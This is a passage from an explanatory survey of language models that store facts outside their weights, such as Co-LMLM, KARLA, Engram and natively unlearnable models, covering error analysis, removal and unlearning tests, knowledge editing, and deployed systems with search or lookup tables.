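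Engram and Memory Decoder, which keep their memory in trained weights, barely improved on PopQA when total parameters were held equal, but Co-LMLM gained 30 points. This fits the counting argument of Houliston and colleagues, since facts in a database don't use up trained parameters. The size of Co-LMLM's backbone hardly mattered. A version with 135 million parameters scored 47.3 on PopQA and 35.0 on FactScore, slightly more than the larger version, though the differences are within the margin of error.

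The gain on T-REx was only 1.1 points, and each score has a margin of error of about one point. The average score on five tests of general language understanding fell from 41.8 to 40.6, where guessing would give 30.7. That gap disappeared when Feldman and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 90 billion tokens of educational web text.

On FactScore, which comes closest to measuring diffuse errors, precision more than tripled, but the source still did not support about two-thirds of the claims in Co-LMLM's biographies. Such claims are not always false. The store covers Wikipedia, so it probably held many of the missing facts. Much of the problem must then lie in how the model queries the store and what it generates between lookups. Training on web text did not help, and left the score at 33.3.

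### Against models that can also look things up

Feldman and colleagues also compare Co-LMLM with much larger models. Their web-trained version scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified, about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models were answering from their weights, because the benchmark is meant to measure what a model has memorised. The result shows that a small model with a store can answer obscure questions that a far larger model without one fails to answer correctly, but not how the two would compare if both could search.

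An appendix reports a fairer test, in which the ordinary model can search too. For each question, a keyword search retrieved four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which were added to the prompt. All the models in the table have 360 million parameters and were trained on the same web text.

| Set-up | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
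| Ordinary model with documents | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with documents | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Documents alone closed about half of the gap between the ordinary model and Co-LMLM on PopQA, and two-thirds of it on SimpleQA Verified. On TriviaQA and T-REx, the ordinary model with documents did better than Co-LMLM without them. T-REx favours document search because its statements come word for word from Wikipedia, so the search can find the original sentence.

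Co-LMLM's remaining lead of 17 points on PopQA is large. However, the search was basic, and a better one might narrow the gap. The ordinary model also wasn't trained to use the passages, whereas Co-LMLM was trained to use its store throughout pretraining. The two methods can be combined, with documents providing context and the store providing exact details, and the combination had the best score in every column of the table.

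### Where the remaining errors come from

Feldman and colleagues sorted the mistakes their web-trained model made on 100 PopQA questions. It answered 55 correctly. Of the 45 errors, 32 followed a lookup that returned the wrong text. In another 12, the model did not look up the fact that the question required. In the remaining one, it retrieved the right answer but did not use it.

Some of the wrong lookups were reasonable. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the model retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book of that name, but the question was about the one by Jonathan Kellerman. Others were plain confusions. Asked who directed the film *The Photo*, the model retrieved the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura. It then looked up more details and described *The Photo* as an American photographic magazine published in Québec. Lookups tend to be missing when the model generates text about something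 other than what was asked. Asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but never the screenwriter.

Because the model sometimes fails to query the store, Feldman and colleagues tried forcing a lookup before each answer. The largest gain was 9.3 points, for the 135-million-parameter model on T-REx. The web-trained model gained 6.4 points on TriviaQA and 5.9 on SimpleQA Verified, but only 2.7 on PopQA, where the forced lookup corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct ones wrong. Forcing a lookup every time is therefore a crude substitute for a model that can identify when it needs one.

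Errors like these are easier to trace than an ordinary model's, because a log records which text the store returned, at what point in the sentence, and from which document. An investigator can then tell whether the store held a false statement, the search picked the wrong entry, or the model never queried the store.

The log is incomplete in two ways. First, Co-LMLM's queries are vectors, so the log shows what each lookup returned but not what the query was for. The earlier LMLM is easier to follow because its queries are in words, but it is less accurate. Second, the words that the model writes between lookups still come from its weights, so errors there are as hard to trace as in any other model. Feldman and colleagues classified errors only on short questions, so nobody knows how many of the unsupported claims in the biographies came from bad lookups and how many from the weights.

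### Adding a store to an existing model

Training a model from scratch is expensive, and every LMLM so far is small. KARLA (June 2026) and Mixture-of-Memories (October 2026) instead attach a store to models that are already pretrained. These models keep the facts they memorised, so they can answer from their weights rather than from the store.

| System | What its developers train | Form of the query | What happens when a lookup fails |
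|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM | A new model | A name and a relation, in words | Usually returns "unknown", which the model has not learned to handle |
| Co-LMLM | A new model | A vector | The model continues from its weights |
| KARLA | An adapter for an existing model | A relation from a fixed list, and a name | The model sees a failure marker and continues from its weights |
| Mixture-of-Memories | Memories and a gate around a frozen model | The user's question | The model answers from its weights and its trained memories |

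Crespin and colleagues connected KARLA to YAGO, a public knowledge base with 109 million facts. Each of the 99 relations they used, such as birthplace or award, has its own token, so the model cannot generate a relation that the database lacks. To find the right subject, a program proposes ten candidates and a small language model chooses among them using the surrounding text. GPT-5 mini turned facts from YAGO into about 37,000 short training paragraphs with the queries written in. As with LMLMs, the training loss excludes the values the database returns.

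They compared KARLA with a baseline that put all the subject's YAGO facts into the prompt. The table shows results for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models they used.

| Set-up | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | FactScore, 0.6B | FactScore, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Facts in the prompt | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| KARLA without descriptions | 56.0 | 66.4 | 24.5 | 38.7 |

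With KARLA, a model of 0.6 billion parameters answered PopQA questions almost as well as one of 8 billion. These scores are much higher than Co-LMLM's, but the test was easier. Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles, which would have made clear which *Rage* the question meant. PopQA's questions also come from Wikidata, the main source of YAGO, so the database was unusually likely to hold the answers.

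The result for biographies is less clear. Crespin and colleagues report that KARLA beat the baseline on both tests, but the baseline scored slightly higher on FactScore at three of the four model sizes. KARLA wrote longer biographies, with about 40 claims each compared with about 31 for the baseline, so it produced more supported claims and more unsupported ones.

KARLA normally adds a short description of the subject to the prompt. Without it (bottom row of the table), the smallest model's FactScore fell almost to that of the model alone, even though the model could still query the database. A model with no information on whether someone is a painter or a footballer will have difficulty selecting useful things to look up. Looking up facts therefore depends on already having some, which supports Karpathy's view that even a small core needs a basic stock of facts.

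KARLA did best when the store contradicted the weights. Crespin and colleagues took 400 subjects and swapped all their facts with those of another subject of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population and area. With no further training, KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the ordinary model with the same facts in its prompt. The gap was widest for the best-known quarter of subjects, at 95.6 against 77.8 per cent, because the ordinary model was most likely to answer from its weights on those subjects. Training a model to copy from a store can make it do so even when the store is wrong.

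### A gate on unreliable facts

A system that always copies what it finds needs a way to reject bad matches. LMLM and Co-LMLM rely on a single similarity threshold. *Mixture-of-Memories* uses more evidence. It works with frozen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to which it adds two trained memories and a store of questions and answers. For each question, it retrieves the best-matching stored answer and calculates

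$$g=\sigma(w\cdot\phi+b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\phi$ lists five pieces of evidence: how well the stored question matches, how far it leads the next-best match, how many words the two questions share, whether other close matches give the same answer, and how probable the model itself finds the first token of that answer. If $g$ reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the answer and gives it a weight of 0.8 in the prediction of each token. Since that is more than half, the model copies the answer exactly. If $g$ falls short, the system ignores the store.

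The gate estimates whether the retrieved answer is correct, but it has no outside check on whether the stored fact is true. It either copies the retrieved answer or lets the model answer without it, and never prompts the model to abstain.

Across five question-answering benchmarks, the complete system raised the average score from 32.1 to 37.1 for Mistral-7B and from 33.2 to 36.8 for Llama 3.1. Putting retrieved documents in the prompt instead gave 33.4 for Mistral and 30.3 for Llama. On questions that combine several facts, however, retrieved documents did much better than the system, scoring 29.8 against 23.0 with Mistral. Both the store and the trained memories contributed to the system's averages. The store also held questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which match the test more closely than an encyclopedia would.

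A separate experiment tested the gate more directly. For each model, the researchers took 200 facts the model had got wrong and wrote them into an empty store. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5 per cent to 100 per cent for Llama and 99.5 per cent for Mistral. The test used the same wording as the stored questions, so it shows that the system can read back what it stored, but it doesn't show whether the system would recognise a rephrased question.

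The researchers then asked each model 200 questions that it already answered correctly and whose answers were not in the store. The gate should have rejected every match, and it made one mistake in 400. Llama had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, but the gate accepted an entry for another question, which changed the answer to "May 11, 2018". The error rate was low, but the store held only 200 facts. The researchers warn that a larger store has more entries that could wrongly match each question, and they recommend the design for targeted updates rather than very large collections. Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store is more than a million times larger, and wrong matches are its main source of error.

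## What is lost when a memory is switched off or deleted

High scores on factual questions don't show where a model keeps its facts. A model with a store or a lookup table may also have learned many of the same facts in its backbone. A removal test checks for this by switching off the memory and measuring what the model can no longer do. If the memory holds the facts and the backbone does everything else, accuracy on factual questions should fall sharply while other abilities remain.

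### Why removal can mislead

Removing a memory can make a model worse even on text that doesn't need the knowledge stored there, because the model was never trained to work without it. Suppose a backbone and a memory add their outputs together, and the right total for some sentence is 1. The memory holds no knowledge that the sentence needs but happens to contribute 0.2, so training stops correcting the backbone once it contributes 0.8. Without the memory, the total falls to 0.8, although a backbone trained alone would have reached 1.

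In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) proved a version of this for a simple two-layer network and saw the same effect in a transformer. They let repeated stories update only one group of neurons and all other text update only another. Removing the first group made the model's predictions on new stories worse, although it should have made no difference, and the damage grew as training went on.

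If a model performs worse after its memory is removed, this shows that the model depends on the memory, but not that the memory contained everything the model lost. A better test compares the remaining model with one that never learned the facts in question. If the two behave alike, the removal erased those facts without affecting anything else.

### Engram without its table

Cheng and colleagues suppressed the output of Engram's lookup table and left the backbone unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on factual benchmarks, with TriviaQA the lowest, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension. In a reading test the answer is in the prompt, so attention can find it without the table.

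The contrast is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Cheng and colleagues warn that the model had never trained without its table, and they focus on these two groups because the results for more mixed tasks were too noisy. The model did best on C3, a multiple-choice test, where guessing raises the score far more than it would on open trivia questions.

The TriviaQA result also shows that a removal test is a poor measure of a memory's benefit. The Engram model scored 50.7 with its table and 29 per cent of that, about 15, with the table switched off. The matched model without a table scored 48.8. Switching off the table therefore lowered the score by about 36 points, while building the model with one had raised it by only 1.9. The matched model must have stored in its experts most of what the Engram model needed its table to recall.

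The test also doesn't show whether the lost facts were all stored in the table. Some may still be in the backbone, which can't retrieve them without the signals it normally gets from the table. Researchers could check by briefly training the backbone without the table, on text that doesn't mention the tested facts. If any of those facts came back, they must already have been in the backbone.

### Co-LMLM without its store

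Feldman and colleagues switched off Co-LMLM's store by stopping the model from producing the marker that starts a lookup, so it had to answer from its weights. The table compares the results at 360 million parameters with those of the ordinary model.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM without its store |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
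| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

T-REx is the most informative row, because the ordinary model had learned so few of the facts in the three question-answering tests that Co-LMLM's weights could hardly hold fewer. On T-REx, the ordinary model scored 46.3 per cent and Co-LMLM without its store scored 27.4 per cent, which is good evidence that training kept many facts out of the weights. The gap may be somewhat inflated, because Co-LMLM was trained to look facts up at the points where it now had to produce them unaided. Its remaining correct answers probably include some that can be guessed from the wording, and some facts that ended up in the weights because of faulty annotations.

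Even without its store, Co-LMLM had a larger share of supported claims in its biographies than the ordinary model did on FactScore, which seems odd. The 135-million-parameter version (18.0 against 10.4) and the web-trained version (16.2 against 11.9) showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Feldman and colleagues don't explain it.

One plausible explanation is that Co-LMLM becomes vaguer. After "was born on", an ordinary model produces a date even if it never learned the right one, but Co-LMLM has learned to start a lookup. If it can't, it may continue with something more general, such as the person's nationality or profession, which is more likely to be true. Vagueness would raise FactScore, but a vague answer would be marked wrong on a trivia question that needs a name.

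One test of this explanation would be to count the claims in each biography and sort them by how specific they are. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) counted claims for the earlier LMLM in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, and found 33.7 per biography against 32.4 for an ordinary model. The LMLM's higher precision therefore didn't come from writing fewer claims, but its store was switched on. If the explanation is right, training a model to look facts up reduces diffuse errors even when no store is available, because the model makes fewer precise claims that it can't support.

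### Blocking and replacing Apple's memory blocks

Pouransari and colleagues tested their 410-million-parameter model on atomic numbers while withholding the one-sixteenth of the memory bank that best matched each question. Accuracy fell from 70 to 20 per cent. The model loaded other memory blocks instead, so it still ran with a memory of the usual size. Some of the fall may therefore have come from misleading information in the replacement blocks rather than from missing information. In one example, the wrong blocks led the largest model to give fermium the atomic number of uranium.

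The generic block trained as a control allows a fairer test, because the model used it for about one training example in 17 and fetched blocks for the rest. Replacing the fetched blocks with the generic one lowered scores on benchmarks of specific knowledge by 3.6 to 4.6 points across the three model sizes. Scores on benchmarks that need only common knowledge, many of which supply a passage to read, fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

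Performance on tests of specific knowledge fell more, as intended, but it didn't collapse. Guessing explains part of the remaining performance, since several of the tests are multiple-choice, but the backbone must also hold much of the knowledge they require.

### Memorisation sinks

Apple's blocks hold knowledge that the developers want to keep. In 2025, Ghosal and colleagues instead wanted memorised text to collect in neurons that they could remove, because models memorise documents that recur in their training text, which can expose private or copyrighted material.

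They first tried to find and remove the neurons responsible for memorised text in ordinary models. This worked fairly well for random strings of tokens. For natural stories, it either left much of the memorised text in place or damaged the model's predictions on other stories. They also proved, for a simplified network, that gradient descent tends to make the network memorise with the same features it uses for general predictions.

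Their solution was to reserve neurons before training starts. In each feed-forward layer, 70 per cent of the neurons are shared and run on every document. The rest form a pool of memorisation sinks. Each document's identifier selects 30 per cent of the pool, and the selection is the same every time the document recurs.

Memorised text builds up in the sinks because of interference, although nothing forces it there. Training on any other document can overwrite what the shared neurons have learned about a particular story. The story's sinks are active for fewer other documents, so they retain more. Once the sinks can reproduce the story, the model makes few errors on it, so training does little to store it in the shared neurons again, and traces already there gradually fade. The active sinks also keep changing, so the shared neurons can't rely on any particular set, which makes removing sinks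 later less disruptive.

In a small test, Ghosal and colleagues repeated 100 stories 128 times each in the training data. An ordinary model's loss on these stories fell almost to zero. When all the sinks were removed from the model that had them, its loss on the repeated stories was about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. It still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model did. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. Much of the memorised text was therefore stored in the sinks, but a substantial part was stored in the shared neurons.

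The method also needs reliable identifiers. It still worked when 10 per cent of repetitions had the wrong identifier, but it isolated the stories much less well when 50 per cent did.

### Removing a single source

Deleting every sink doesn't help a developer who has to remove one article and keep the rest. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) solved this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* by assigning sinks to sources, which can be single documents, publishers or topics. They call the resulting models NULLs.

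They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. Each article's title seeded a random number generator, which picked 100 of the sinks for that article. Two articles therefore share 1.25 sinks per layer on average, and about 75,000 articles use each sink. The knowledge from an article depends on its combination of sinks, much as a phrase in Engram depends on its combination of rows.

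To make the model forget an article, the system replaces that article's sinks with those of the most similar article. The model still runs with 100 sinks, as it did in training, so this avoids the main weakness of removal tests.

Ghosal and colleagues measured knowledge with a truth ratio. If $a$ is the correct answer to question $q$, and $w_1,\dots,w_n$ are plausible wrong answers, the ratio is

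$$\mathrm{TR}=\frac{P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$, so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

Removing an article barely changed the ratio for facts that also appeared in other articles, but mostly pushed it towards zero for facts found only in the removed article. The model still got some of those facts right, but so did a model retrained without the article, which must have inferred them from other text. The researchers also tried two methods that retrain a finished model to make unwanted text less probable. Both damaged related facts from other articles about as quickly as they removed the target.

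The strongest evidence comes from a second experiment, which used the seven Harry Potter books as the source and web text as the rest of the training data. With the books' sinks off, the NULL's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better on the NULL than on the other model. Ghosal and colleagues then trained both models on part of the books and measured how quickly they improved on the rest. If the NULL had retained hidden knowledge of the books, it should have improved faster, but it learned at nearly the same pace as the other model. By contrast, after they retrained an ordinary model to forget the books, fewer than 10 training steps reversed the effect.

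A small amount of knowledge stayed behind after removal. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, this leakage was slightly higher when articles shared more of their sinks. Giving each article more sinks let the model store more but had no consistent effect on leakage.

The loss of general ability also seems small. NULLs averaged 56.0 per cent on four benchmarks, against 55.5 for an ordinary model of the same size. Two of the four offer only two choices, so they would show little unless the damage was serious. NULLs also recalled facts from single articles about as well as the ordinary model, but the researchers told the system which article's sinks to use. In practice it would have to pick the article most similar to the question, and it would risk choosing wrongly, as any other router does. It also can't yet combine the sinks of two articles.

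Permanently deleting an article is harder than switching off its sinks. If a developer only stops using the sinks, anyone with the weights and the article's title can turn them back on. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the developer can set those neurons to zero instead, but other articles use them too. Deleting one article this way removes about 1 per cent of every other article's sinks. Deleting 80 would remove about 63 per cent of the pool, because each deletion removes an eightieth of what is left. In a database, any number of entries can be deleted without damaging the rest.

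### Deleting entries from a store

TOFU is a benchmark for unlearning, which means making a trained model forget chosen data. It has 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers, so they can't have been in a model's earlier training data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then make it forget some of them, here 5 per cent. They compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the other 95 per cent. The forgetting counts as successful if a statistical test on the two models' responses about the forgotten authors gives a p-value above 0.05, meaning that it found no reliable difference. TOFU separately measures whether the model can still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

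Feldman and colleagues added the invented authors to Co-LMLM's store, fine-tuned the model, and then deleted the entries for the authors it had to forget. The model passed the test with no further training and no loss of other knowledge. Zhao and colleagues had already found the same with the earlier LMLM. Both groups compared deletion with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less probable. NPO also worsened the model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember.

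The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the store. Feldman and colleagues applied NPO to SmolLM2, a model of the same size that other developers had trained on far more text. Applying NPO to their own ordinary model would be a fairer baseline. Failing to detect a difference also doesn't prove that none exists, and TOFU doesn't include attacks like those in the Harry Potter experiment.

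Real facts are also harder to delete than invented ones. In TOFU, everything about an invented author comes from that author's own 20 questions. In Co-LMLM's Wikipedia store, a painter's date of birth may have separate entries from the painter's own article, a list of painters and an article about a sibling. Deleting the fact means finding every copy, although each entry links to its source, which makes it easy to delete all the entries from one document.

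Deleting an entry can also cause a new error. If another entry is similar enough to pass the threshold, the model may retrieve someone else's date of birth and output it with as much confidence as before.

### Whether a correction spreads

Correcting a fact is harder than deleting it, because other facts may follow from it. Han and colleagues ask whether a developer can correct each kind of memory without side effects.

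WISE, an editing method that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, is designed to limit side effects without an outside store. It copies part of one feed-forward layer into a side memory and writes all edits to the copy. A router sends each question to either the copy or the original. Unless the router makes a mistake, questions unrelated to any edit go through the original weights and get the same answers as before. The edits still share weights with each other, so they can interfere. WISE writes groups of edits to different random subsets of the side memory and then merges the results, which reduces this interference but doesn't rule it out.

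Protecting unrelated facts can leave related ones out of date. If an editor changes Napoleon's birthplace from Ajaccio to Paris, the model should also stop saying that he was born on an island. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found that methods for editing weights often failed to update such implied facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, presumably because the model could reason from it.

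An outside store has the same problem if it holds the implied facts as separate entries. If Napoleon's birthplace were changed to Paris in one entry, another would still give Corsica, and the answer would depend on which one the model retrieved. KARLA's high score on altered facts doesn't address this, because Crespin and colleagues swapped all of a subject's facts at once. A store that held only the birthplace, with a model that worked out the rest, would need just one correction. But the backbone would have to do more reasoning, which small backbones do poorly.

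### Being correctable and being correct

NULLs come closest to full separation, judged by how closely they match a model that never learned the material, but only for sources that the developers defined before training. Co-LMLM keeps many specific facts out of its weights, and its developers can delete them one entry at a time. Engram depends heavily on its table, but different phrases share rows, and nobody has compared the model without its table to one that never learned the facts in it. Apple's backbone keeps much of its specific knowledge even without the blocks fetched for a question.

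Being able to edit or delete a memory does not by itself make a model's answers more accurate. NULLs, for example, let a developer remove any one of 6 million articles but recall facts no better than an ordinary model of the same size. Correcting an entry fixes an error only if the entry was wrong, not if the model retrieved the wrong entry or made a claim without looking anything up. Most of the claims in the biographies Co-LMLM generated lacked support, even though every entry in its store was editable. Someone also has to notice the error first, which is difficult when it is a small detail in an otherwise good answer.

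## How outside memory and lookup tables perform in deployed systems

Most people who use a language model with a separate memory use a simpler system than Co-LMLM. The developer takes an ordinary model, which stores facts in its weights, and lets it search the web or a collection of documents. In 2026 several developers also released models with built-in lookup tables, so there is now some evidence from deployed systems on both designs.

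### Search added to an ordinary model

DeepSeek's chatbot uses both common forms of search, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its fast mode uses retrieval-augmented generation, which puts search results in the prompt. In its "thinking" mode, the model can search, open pages and search again before it answers, which DeepSeek calls agentic search.

DeepSeek found that agentic search consistently gave better answers than the mode it was compared with, especially to complex questions, and cost only slightly more. But the two modes also differ in how much the model reasons. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests what a model has memorised, the longest reasoning setting raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy from 45.0 to 57.9 per cent. Some of agentic search's advantage may therefore come from better recall.

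An assistant that searches for answers can go wrong in several ways. If someone asks when a museum closes on Saturday, the search might return last year's opening hours, which is a retrieval failure. If it returns the right page, the model might misread it and give Sunday's hours, or ignore it and repeat hours it memorised in training. The model might also give the right hours but cite a page that doesn't contain them. Someone checking a log of the search results can spot a retrieval failure, but can't tell from the log whether a model that received the right page misread it or answered from memory.

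Models can override a retrieved page because its text and the model's weights both influence the probability of each token, and nothing forces the model to copy the text. In Crespin and colleagues' test with altered facts, ordinary models overrode the page most often on well-known subjects. Always following the page would cause other errors, since it may be outdated or about a different subject.

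A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. Let $m$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory, $r$ the share for which the search finds the answer, and $u$ the share of those that the model then gets right. Let $d$ be the drop in accuracy when the search returns only unhelpful pages. If the search is equally likely to succeed on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't, search changes accuracy by

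$$r\,(u-m)-(1-r)\,d$$

Suppose a search finds the answer 70 per cent of the time and lowers accuracy by 10 points when it fails. A weak model that is right 30 per cent of the time from memory ($m=0.3$) and 80 per cent of the time when the search finds the answer ($u=0.8$) would improve by 32 points, to 62 per cent. A strong model with $m=0.8$ and $u=0.95$ would improve by only 7.5 points, but it would be more accurate without search than the weak model with it. Search makes a model slightly worse on subjects where it is already right as often from memory as from the page.

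### The same models with and without tools

Developers often report scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions chosen to be very hard for AI. The tools usually include web search and may include others, such as running code, so the gains don't come only from looking up facts. The first six rows of the table come from *DeepSeek-V4* and the last three from DeepSeek's September report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

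| Model | Correct without tools (%) | Correct with tools (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.6 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.0 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.7 | 48.2 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.4 | 54.0 | 17.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.7 | 50.4 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 63.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.5 | 59.8 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 36.8 | 63.9 | 27.1 |

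Every model did better with tools, and within each report the model that scored highest without them gained the least. Kimi K2.6 rose from fifth of six to first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost 20 points below Claude Opus 5 without tools but matched it with tools. These results give some support to Karpathy's idea that a model can make up for limited knowledge by looking things up, although V4.1-Flash, with 748 billion parameters, is not a small core.

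The size of these gains depends heavily on the test conditions. With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.2 per cent in the earlier report and 60.0 per cent in the September one. That difference is about as large as the typical gain in the table, and it could come from an updated model, better tools or a different selection of questions. A model with web access may also find a published benchmark's questions and answers online.

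Like the Engram benchmarks, these scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. With tools, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed to answer 36.1 per cent of the questions correctly, which includes any it declined to answer.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026) is closer to a controlled comparison. It tested five Qwen3 models on detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations in text, with and without results from the same web search service. Search improved performance on all three tasks and reduced the number of "uncertain" responses. It helped weaker models more than stronger ones, which improved only marginally. Even with search, weaker models could still perform worse than the best models without it, as in the calculation above.

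The researchers attribute the limits to incomplete or poorly matched search results and to weaker models' difficulty using them. Spotting errors in someone else's text is a different task from avoiding errors in one's own, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary answers. Having fewer uncertain responses is an improvement only if the more confident ones that replace them are correct.

### False recommendations that survived a search

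*Skills That Don't Exist*, an audit from July 2026, shows that a model can search and still give a false answer. It tested recommendations of agent skills, which are packaged instructions that a user can add to an AI agent. The researchers took requests from sources such as Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Exchange, and counted the recommended skills that didn't exist.

Three of the four standalone models in the study had built-in web search and were instructed to verify each name before giving it. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 49.4 per cent and GLM-4.5-Air had a rate of 51.4 per cent. Most of the invented names were plausible, and the researchers point out that a web search can confirm that a phrase exists without confirming that it names a skill. The models therefore failed partly because they treated weak evidence as proof.

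The fourth model had no search and a lower rate of false recommendations, 36.7 per cent, though several agents with search had even lower rates. The fourth model recommended nothing for 56.8 per cent of requests. The researchers say this caution makes its rate look artificially low, but it would also prevent many false recommendations to users. If the model gave one name each time it answered, about 16 requests in 100 would produce a false one. The study didn't run the same model with and without search, so it can't show whether search made the others better or worse.

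An exact lookup would suit this task better than a web search. The researchers scored the answers by matching each name against skills that exist, and an assistant could make the same check before replying. A missing entry would be clear evidence that the name was wrong, whereas a web search for a plausible phrase nearly always returns something.

Auditors who use search to check answers face the same difficulty. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark of three-turn conversations that tests GPT and Claude models with and without web search. Its judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, reads the whole response when it checks code, because a search for a single function call can wrongly return "not found" and make a correct answer look like a hallucination. The judge flags the response if any installation step, import or function call is false. This method suits errors spread through a response, since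 one wrong detail is enough to flag it, but it counts a response with one false detail the same as one with ten.

The benchmark leaves out Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links that Gemini's search returned. Inaccessible links make any retrieval product hard to audit, because without the source nobody can tell whether the assistant misread a page or cited one that doesn't support its answer.

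### Released models with lookup tables

The main known examples of released models with internal lookup tables come from four developers.

| Model | Size of the table | What selects the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3n and Gemma 4 | 256 numbers per token in each layer, in one version of Gemma 3n | The current token |
| Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite | Over 30 billion of 68.5 billion parameters | Short sequences of tokens |
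| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion parameters, beside a model of 125 billion | Short sequences of tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion parameters, beside a backbone of 552 billion | Sequences of two to four tokens |

DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, indicates that the V4 models didn't contain Engram, although some blog posts say they did. The report's section on future work says that the company will explore "more sparse embedding modules" and cites the Engram paper. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a description of the architecture published on the day of V4's release, doesn't mention Engram.

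DeepSeek added Engram, a lookup table, to its next release, V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek V4.1重回国产一哥！*, an article on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), reports that DeepSeek would redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. This made V4.1-Flash the only model available through DeepSeek's API until V4.1-Pro arrives. An October update kept the lookup table.

The developers justify these tables by gains in capability and efficiency, not by a reduction in false statements. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says Engram is there "to strengthen model capabilities". DeepSeek dropped the part of the original design that mixes in earlier positions, because the benefit didn't justify the extra complexity when running the model. For LongCat-Flash-Lite, Liu and colleagues emphasise lower loss, faster generation and good results on coding and agent tasks.

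A large part of the appeal of lookup tables is that they can be kept on cheap storage. A guide from the software company Unsloth, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, explains that the model's table can stay on an ordinary solid-state drive, with rows loaded as needed. This keeps 111 to 203 gigabytes out of working memory, depending on how far the user compresses the model.

### Alibaba's matched comparison

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, contains the most useful new test of lookup tables. As Cheng and colleagues did for Engram, the team held the total parameter count constant and moved some parameters from experts to a lookup table. The last column of the table below gives the average score on nine benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and languages.

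| Share of parameters in the table | Training loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.202 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 58.1 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 58.0 |

In the Qwen team's tests, loss was lowest with a quarter of the parameters in the table, which agrees with earlier work, but benchmark scores did not clearly improve. On MMLU, where Cheng and colleagues reported a gain of 3.0 points for Engram, the version with a quarter of its parameters in the table scored 67.7, compared with 68.3 for the version without a table. This makes it doubtful that moving parameters from experts to a table reliably improves a model's answers, but it doesn't overturn Cheng and colleagues' findings, because the Qwen team used a different model, different training text and a single table layer.

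The team had more success when it added a table as extra capacity, without removing any experts. The average score rose from 50.2 without a table to 53.3 with one that had 20 times as many entries as the model's vocabulary. Larger tables continued to lower the loss, but the average stayed between 53.3 and 53.6. Scores on one Chinese exam kept rising, from 66.9 with no table to 74.9 with the largest.

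The Qwen team also tried tables of a fixed size at different depths. The loss was 1.585 without a table and 1.541 with one at either layer 2 or layer 25. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a table helps mainly by reducing how much the early layers have to compute, since a table at layer 25 comes too late to do that. Cheng and colleagues had found that the benefit shrank with depth, but they tested a much smaller model with 12 layers.

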